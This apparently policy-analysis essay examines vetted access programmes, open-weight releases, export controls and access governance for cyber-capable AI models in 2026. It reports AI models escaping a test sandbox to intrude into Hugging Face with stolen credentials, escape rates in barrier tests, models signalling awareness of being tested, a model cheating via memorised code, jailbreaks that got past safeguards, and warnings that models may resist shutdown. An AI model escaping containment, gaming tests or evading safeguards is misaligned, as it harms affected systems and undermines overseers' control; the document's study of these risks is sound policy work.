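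Google used vetting to release Gemini 4 Carbon in stages. It gave the model to selected cybersecurity companies in late October and opened it to developers and paying subscribers in November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reports that Google wanted to keep evaluating its safeguards and hear from the first users before widening access. Security professionals can still apply to Fairwind.

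Anthropic, by contrast, paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones, on 30 November. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent actions as first steps towards rules he wants written into law.

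The pause follows from the way Anthropic releases its models. The public can use Fable only because its filters block the uses that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. If the filters are too weak for the next model, the company can offer it only to vetted users or to nobody. Either way, it gives up a lot of revenue. The benefit to the public depends partly on whether competitors release equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

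### What approval is worth

Approval makes a large difference for some security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that AI models kept refusing their requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building an attack from several software flaws.

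| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue barely helped with these requests. It is meant for more routine work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from some researchers that Blue's limits leave them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Independent researchers can't normally apply for Red, because OpenAI accepts only organisations.

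The test measured whether a model responded, not how well it did the job. When OpenAI asked its models to find and write up flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because some of its reports were shorter and less detailed.

Better filters can also reduce the need for vetting. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says the safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, many legitimate users got what they needed without applying for vetted access. In the simple model of vetting, such an improvement was worth more than catching the last malicious applicant.

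That model also requires the share of malicious applicants whom the developer admits, which is much harder to find out. Google's announcement gives the number of partners but not the number of applicants it rejected, and even the number of rejections would not show how many approved users had lied. A developer could estimate the rate by hiring people to apply under false pretences, as security companies do when they test a building's front desk.

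Vetted users also give up some privacy. OpenAI has agreed to keep no records of some business customers' requests. According to Help Net Security's April report, it may not offer its more permissive models on those terms, especially to customers who reach them through another company's platform. Without records, OpenAI would find it much harder to notice that an approved user had started attacking people. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI lets customers keep such an agreement only if they set up a separate system for safety checks.

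### Unauthorised users and fake accounts

Project Glasswing failed to keep outsiders from using its model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private online group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly through the access of someone who worked for an outside contractor. Bloomberg described the group as curious about new models rather than criminal. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

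Anthropic had chosen its first partners carefully, but vetting an organisation doesn't mean vetting everyone who works for it or its suppliers. Many more people could have shared access than a list of 50 names suggests. Monitoring doesn't seem to have helped quickly either, since the unauthorised use went on for about two weeks before the news came out.

Still, hosting limited the damage. The group had used the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access. Meta couldn't do that after LLaMA's weights leaked.

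Newer programmes have rules that make it harder to use someone else's access. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that an attacker can't copy by stealing a password. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved networks, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. These measures work better against a stolen login than against an approved employee who helps a friend use the model.

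Fake accounts can do more lasting damage, because people can use them to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with the model.

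That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Checking accounts one at a time would miss much of the problem, so a developer has to look for patterns across thousands of them. It can close the accounts it finds, but it can't take back the answers they received. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, and if the copy's developer publishes the weights, anyone can download it.

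The accusation came from a competitor of the three companies, and the number of messages doesn't show how much their models improved. The accounts were on Anthropic's ordinary service, not in a trusted access programme. Identity checks would have made 24,000 accounts much harder to open, but they would also have required millions of ordinary customers to show documents. A developer could limit the checks to heavy users. CNA reports that OpenAI is also seeing more attempts at distillation.

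### Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. OpenAI later found that the intruder was its own AI models, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models had broken out of an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them.

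The defenders had little time to investigate the intrusion, and when they tried to use AI to do it, the models' safeguards blocked them. Records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and code, so a filter that checks only the text can easily misclassify an investigation as another attack. Wybitul's scheme is meant to prevent this kind of error.

A trusted access programme helps in an emergency only if the victim joined before the emergency began. OpenAI reviews each application to Daybreak, and an administrator then has to turn on access. A bank with a large security team will probably have joined already, but a small company that has never had a serious attack has little reason to apply. Developers could offer a faster check for victims of an ongoing attack, but that would give attackers a reason to fake an attack.

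Vetting users would not have prevented the intrusion, because no outside user had asked for it. Even a trustworthy expert with a legitimate task may cause an accident if the model goes beyond its instructions. So developers also have to change how the models behave, particularly when they remove safeguards for approved users.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. In tests without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds for customers, the model went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic reports a similar improvement across more than 1,800 test scenarios with deliberately weak barriers. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the barrier in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent.

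These are large improvements, but model outputs increasingly include remarks that the model may be being tested. Such remarks were more frequent in Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour outside the tests harder to predict.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The main argument for giving defenders special access is that they can find and repair flaws before attackers learn to exploit them. Between April and July 2026, some members of Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). At the consulting company Booz Allen, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days. The company said a review of that size used to take a larger team several months. Anthropic has not published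 how serious the 129,000 flaws were or what share of them have been fixed.

Better information is available about the smaller set of flaws in Anthropic's public ledger for Project Glasswing. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed the ledger in November, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his counts.

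| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, according to Anthropic | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Confirmed as real and not duplicates | 5,276 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

About 4 per cent of the confirmed flaws were marked as fixed after seven months. The rate seemed to be falling, because the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes since September.

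Possible flaws are being found faster than people can check them. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The work then passes to the maintainers, who in open-source projects are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. By early November he had checked 34 and concluded that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. One project's results can't establish the overall error rate, but many false alarms will leave volunteers less time for real flaws.

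The ledger probably makes the programme as a whole look worse than it is. Members also searched their own software, and a company can order its staff to repair the flaws they find, which it can't do with volunteers. But without figures on the repairs, outsiders can't tell how many of the 129,000 flaws remain.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on supplying repairs for software flaws. By April its tool Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws, according to Help Net Security. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and helped build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. CNA reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun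 releasing fixes. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, says that the owners had patched everything, but CNA's narrower account is safer to rely on.

The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Many criminal groups could afford that if they had the model, which is a good argument for checking who gets it.

A new model can find bugs that a careful search with an earlier one missed. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Yet Mythos 5.2 made roughly twice as many discoveries as Mythos 5.1. Defenders therefore need a new head start with each major improvement, including improvements in the models that attackers can get.

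A company could repair its own website in the few weeks between Carbon's restricted launch and its public release. That would often be too little time to deal with a flaw in shared code, because the maintainers have to check the report, write a fix and persuade thousands of other organisations to install it. A developer could decide when to widen access based on how many of the serious flaws its model has found are still unfixed, instead of choosing a date in advance.

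## Is publishing a model's weights an indiscriminate release?

A developer that publishes a model's weights does not check who downloads them, and it cannot restrict access again if it later decides that it released them too soon. Strictly speaking, then, every open-weight release is indiscriminate, however careful the developer was beforehand.

"Indiscriminate" describes only who can get the model, not how dangerous it is. Supermarkets sell aspirin to almost anybody, and this isn't reckless, because a regulator has judged the product instead of each customer. Similarly, before publishing a model, a developer can test it, remove dangerous knowledge from it, or wait until other people have improved their defences. The comparison fails when the judgement turns out to be wrong, because a developer can't recall published weights the way a drug company can recall a bad batch of aspirin.

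### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer vet or monitor users, correct every copy or recall the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these losses as permanent. Anyone who holds the weights can bypass the model's safeguards, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

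At least one attempt to recall a published model has failed. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts that people did not discover that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, could produce child sexual abuse material until after it was public. Its publisher eventually took it down, but copies stayed in circulation. Altered copies also make recall difficult. Kumari (2026) reports that several developers published modified versions of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, within days of its launch (*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

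Honest users, though, often want a model that nobody can take away from them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A company running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have lost access to it.

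### The case for openness

Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that the industry also feared a US ban on Chinese models that summer, and that several of its leaders publicly opposed one. Microsoft organised an open letter in reply. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

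Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still argues against prohibition, and one of its main reasons is that outsiders can examine an open model in detail, whereas a closed one can fail in ways they never see.

Two tests from 2026 suggest that outsiders can study a model more easily once its weights are public. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in the days before its weights were due to be published. The way Moonshot hosted it limited them to some of their usual tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how Irregular, a security company, used the official file of GLM-5.3's published weights to test how well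 the model found flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. Scores on such tests may therefore exaggerate how well it finds flaws in unfamiliar software.

But finding a fault in an open model doesn't repair it. The letter compares open weights with open-source software, where users install a fix because they want the protection. A criminal who wants to use a model's dangerous abilities has no reason to install a version without them.

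The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This is most persuasive for defenders whom the vetted programmes exclude or serve poorly. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, the hosted models' safeguards blocked its requests. A team with its own open-weight model would not have depended on another company's filters. But attackers can download the same weights, so the net effect depends on who makes better use of them.

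Microsoft and its co-signatories also want organisations to be able to reserve the most expensive models for the hardest problems. Using cheaper models for the rest can save a lot of money. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, cost $6.12 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents. At those prices, hospitals and small companies could do much more with their budgets, but extortionists could too.

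Others defend openness more generally. Jeremy Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by fast.ai, the research and teaching group he co-founded, compares an AI model to a general-purpose computer. He argues that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm, so he would regulate harmful uses rather than model development. He also fears that strict licensing would concentrate power. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure, and that American rules penalising them would give other countries the lead in open models.

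Howard's approach works well when the police can find the culprit and the victim can recover. It offers less protection against very large or untraceable attacks. Anderljung and Hazell thought restrictions on capabilities were easiest to justify in those cases.

### The case for caution

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues set out the cautious position in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI, but expected some future models to be dangerous enough for the risks to outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers should not publish those models, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the same benefits, such as giving researchers access without publishing the weights.

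This claim is narrower than opposition to open models. Seger herself now says the clearest argument for them is that they stop a few companies from controlling the technology, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). OpenAI has also been on both sides. It signed the July letter, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

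The best-known figures on the two sides of this debate are Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who wants more open American models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favors more caution. Both have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with cheaper open ones.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately trained it to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known software flaws, it scored 84.5 per cent, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

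As a precaution, Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after further tests and work on the safeguards. An analyst quoted by the journalists Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. That restriction is hard to enforce once anyone can download the weights, unless the published version lacks those abilities.

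The published version still had a lot of ability. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported Anthropic's own tests of it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In one test, ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser and tries to build a working attack, called an exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded fully in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. In another experiment, a researcher spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 over a day. The model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

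Anthropic also found that simple methods usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, but acknowledged that defenders would benefit too. Anthropic reported the browser flaws to the software's maintainers and called for governments to test sufficiently capable models independently.

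Critics questioned Anthropic's motive and whether the danger was new. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models, was preparing to go public, and had released two new models days after calling for a slower pace. It added that open models without safeguards were already common, and that running the full GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the threat might be overstated, because Kimi K3 had failed to take full control of the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

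The commercial motive is a good reason to look for other evidence, and CAISI has provided some. It judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, and Anthropic said its results broadly matched CAISI's. Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is a later and stronger model. The point about computing power is better, but a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, needs less. Given public information about two known flaws, Flash built a working exploit in eight hours. A person spent 20 minutes on the job, and running the model cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

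But these results come from isolated test systems. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks in any attempt, although that was the best result by an open-weight model in Irregular's testing. None of the tests measures how many real attacks the release has caused.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, more thoroughly assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it published in summer 2026. The company describes the assessment in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

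1. The company first tested the models itself. It checked what they knew about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could put the knowledge to use. It also tried harmful requests in 17 languages, alongside harmless ones that looked similar.
2. Four outside organisations then got early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme against its overseers or sabotage their work.
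3. The company ran a fine-tuning study, in which it trained the model further to find out how dangerous other people could make it.
4. Finally, it compared Inkling with the open-weight models that were already public. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. In its internal tests, both models had scored similarly to the existing ones.

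The fine-tuning study is especially important for an open-weight model. Ordinary safety tests examine the model as the developer built it, but once the weights are published, the public can have any version that someone is able to make from them. Testing only the refusals the developer trained in is not enough, because an attacker will remove those first.

Thinking Machines writes that releasing weights "indiscriminately" is not safe, and evidently does not think it released Inkling that way. It uses the word to mean releasing a model without enough testing. People who call all open-weight releases indiscriminate usually mean that nobody checks the users. Much of the disagreement over the word comes from these two meanings, and both sides can agree that Thinking Machines tested Inkling carefully and does not know who is using it.

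The comparison with existing models worked because Inkling was not the most capable model available. For a stronger model, Thinking Machines suggests widening access in stages. For example, it could start with monitored access to a hosted model, then let customers adapt the model on the company's computers, and give vetted defenders early access. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends making each step towards openness depend on demonstrated safety.

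Thinking Machines also hopes to separate dangerous knowledge from general ability, but treats this as an unsolved research problem. The most promising method is to leave the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a fairly small language model's training data. The gap in its knowledge survived far more retraining than ordinary safeguards do, and the model was no worse at unrelated tasks. But it could still use dangerous information when given it, for instance through a search tool.

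Filtering is less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Even so, Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have tried to reduce the danger by releasing advanced models with weakened offensive cyber abilities, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. This probably makes the models less useful to honest security testers, much as a filter on a hosted model does, but the developer can't lift the restriction for testers it trusts.

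### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that even the company's most powerful models would be open, according to Russian accounts quoted by АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. DeepSeek says it still supports openness, but it now places conditions on publication.

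DeepSeek assesses hosted access and publication of the weights separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval for one does not authorise the other, so the company could keep offering a model on its website without ever allowing downloads. Any model it plans to publish must be tested in all four areas with the hosted service's protections switched off.

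DeepSeek then gives the model a level in each area of risk. The table is based on the accounts in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and 刘's (2026) *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Level | Ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | DeepSeek analyses whether the model would cross a red line, applies strict measures to reduce the risk, gets its ethics committee's approval, and considers a staged release |
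| L3 | At least equal to the world's best | No publication unless the analysis finds a sufficient safety margin below the red line, which DeepSeek must record internally |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Assessing each area separately is sensible, because a model can be mediocre in general and still unusually good at hacking. Under the policy, a model that can deceive people is also less worrying if it shows no tendency to do so. The distinction between ability and tendency is useful for judging loss of control, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since someone with the weights can change a model's tendencies.

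The policy's weakest part is enforcement. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them. It judges DeepSeek's own products and keeps the record of the safety margin inside the company. DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. Readers of the policy can't tell how much help with a cyberattack would cross a red line.

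Still, this is far more than Chinese developers have usually published. The Bulgarian report cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31.

### How one release can justify the next

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open-weight models, and DeepSeek's L1 makes a similar comparison. Both are open to the usual objection to marginal-risk comparisons, which is that each release raises the baseline for the next.

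When a release is judged by the risk it adds, the least cautious company in effect sets the standard for all the others. Suppose a developer had finished a model exactly as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 in early July 2026. The strongest open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which had never built a full exploit in the harder of Anthropic's tests. Publishing the new model would have added a lot of risk, and DeepSeek's rules would have required at least an L2 review. By September, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, so publishing the developer's model would have added very little risk. A slightly weaker model would now count as L1, although two months earlier it would have been the most dangerous open model in the world.

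One remedy is to judge a model by what it can do, regardless of what else is available. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues for assessing the risks of Chinese models in absolute terms, not only by how far they trail American ones. DeepSeek's red lines are also meant to be absolute, but according to accounts of its policy, the red-line analysis is required only from L2 upwards. Requiring it at L1 as well would close the gap.

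Thinking Machines partly accepts the objection. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient".

### What a few months are worth

A developer that keeps its model closed can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but usually can't prevent it, because somebody else will eventually publish a model with the same ability. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that security experts disagreed mainly about how quickly China would catch up, not whether it would.

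The table gives estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models released from January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), on short tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, on attacks against simulated networks | AISI | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026), on a combined score | CAISI | About 4 months |

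AISI treats the figure for simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The lag could be longer in other subjects. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability resembled that of a closed model released six months earlier, compared with four months for cyber ability.

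Kimi K3 shows why a single figure can mislead. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on the 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, in April. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A model that could complete the attack would therefore be available for download less than four months after a restricted model first did so.

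On average, however, Kimi K3 reached only step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench it scored 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but never took full control of a target. The best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. An open model may match an achievement once long before it can repeat it reliably, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can try many times on many poorly defended targets.

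For the public, the lag can be even shorter than these figures, because CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with American models that included some available only to vetted users. People without that access may have got certain abilities for the first time from a free download.

The value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix before an equally capable open model arrives. Suppose they know of 1,000 serious flaws and fix 50 a month. After a four-month delay, 800 are left. Doubling the delay would leave 600, and so would doubling the repair rate. Doubling the repair rate is probably easier, since one country can pay for more repairs but can't make every developer in the world wait.

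For shared code, defenders seem to have used most of their head start to find flaws rather than fix them. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But judging by VulnCheck's figures, only about 200 of the roughly 2,700 flaws in the public ledger were marked as fixed in September, just after GLM-5.3 came out.

Governments also need time to assess a model before its weights are released. The two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before its weights were due to be released. That is enough time to warn defenders, but not enough for them to make many repairs. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of every advanced Chinese release, so that defenders would at least know where to look first.

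These estimates apply only to cyberattacks. A company can patch a website in an afternoon, but nobody can develop a vaccine and distribute it around the world in four months. The delay would have to be much longer for a model that helps people make pathogens to achieve the same protection, unless governments used the time to set up a faster defense, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

Distillation could shorten the lag further. Anthropic accused Moonshot and other companies of copying Claude through fake accounts, although the accusation does not establish how much such copying contributed to Kimi K3. The July letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve and evaluate models, and calls for separate legal remedies for unlawful copying. If distillation does speed up open models, a developer gains less time than it expects by hosting its model instead of publishing the weights,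 even if nobody steals them.

### Where export controls can still act

American export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public, and they would be hard to enforce against a file with copies all over the world. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints".

The most obvious time to control a model is before its developer publishes the weights. The June order against Anthropic took effect quickly because the company controlled every copy of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Had Anthropic already published the weights, nobody could have switched off every copy. But Washington can give such an order only to developers within its reach, and the strongest open models of 2026 came from China. Stopping American companies from publishing would not have delayed the release of GLM-5.3.

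Beijing could do more to restrict open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have expected the Chinese government to force its developers to close their models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. The open releases continued, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping said that China must encourage open source. But official attitudes may be changing. In September a Chinese standards committee warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get around their protections and resist being switched off.

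Export controls can also cover the chips that developers need to train models and users need to run them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. By the summer of 2026, Chinese developers were still only about four months behind in cyber ability, although nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the restrictions.

After publication, the companies that rent out computing power may also be able to limit misuse. The full GLM-5.3 needs so much hardware that many users will reach it through a host, which can identify its customers, look for signs of an attack and close accounts. A customer that one host turns away can try a less careful one in another country, or use the Flash version on a smaller machine. Rules for hosts would therefore work best against occasional criminals, and much less well against government hackers who have their own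 data centre.

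## Who decides who gets access, and who is left out?

A developer that hosts its model can choose its customers. In June 2026 the US government began to influence that choice, first by barring foreigners from two Anthropic models and then by limiting the first customers for an OpenAI model. An independent body could also decide who gets access, as medical boards do when they license doctors, but none of the large developers' access programmes works that way.

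| Who decides | What they know | What they gain | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | How the model behaves and what customers do with it | Revenue, and less blame if something goes wrong | Owners, customers and, if somebody sues, the courts |
| The government | Criminal records and secret intelligence, but often little about the model | Safer national systems, and perhaps better tools for its own spies | Voters, the legislature and the courts, if they can find out what it did |
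| An independent licensing body | Whatever the law lets it demand from developers and applicants | Fees and a reputation for good judgement | The legislature that created it, and a court or tribunal that hears appeals |

A developer has good reason to approve access for a large company that will spend millions, and much less reason to take an hour to review a volunteer's application. Rejected applicants can complain, but the developer usually doesn't have to explain its decision.

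Some government agencies also have a stake in who gets access. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. An agency that relies on software flaws to break into systems may not want every foreign defender to have the best tool for finding those flaws.

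A licensing body would not have the developer's or the government's conflict of interest, but it would start out knowing less than either. Its staff might also grow close to the companies they oversee, especially if they hope to work for one later.

### The order and the directive of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models. The framework would cover models whose hacking abilities passed a threshold in classified tests, and the director of the NSA would decide which ones did. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. A clause stated that nothing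 in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. On 12 June it received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

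The government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main backers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

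Anthropic objected that if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, developers could hardly release any. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the directive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

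The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, gave more weight to the government's side. Anthropic had itself judged the version without strong safeguards too dangerous for the public, and if people could easily get round Fable's safeguards, the public would have had roughly that version. On a Friday evening, officials could not be sure how far the jailbreak went, so a short suspension was a reasonable precaution. Barring people by nationality was harder to justify, because the flaw was in the product and the jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American.

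Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the directive's most likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never against all foreigners. The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis, so customers who had lost access had nothing to challenge.

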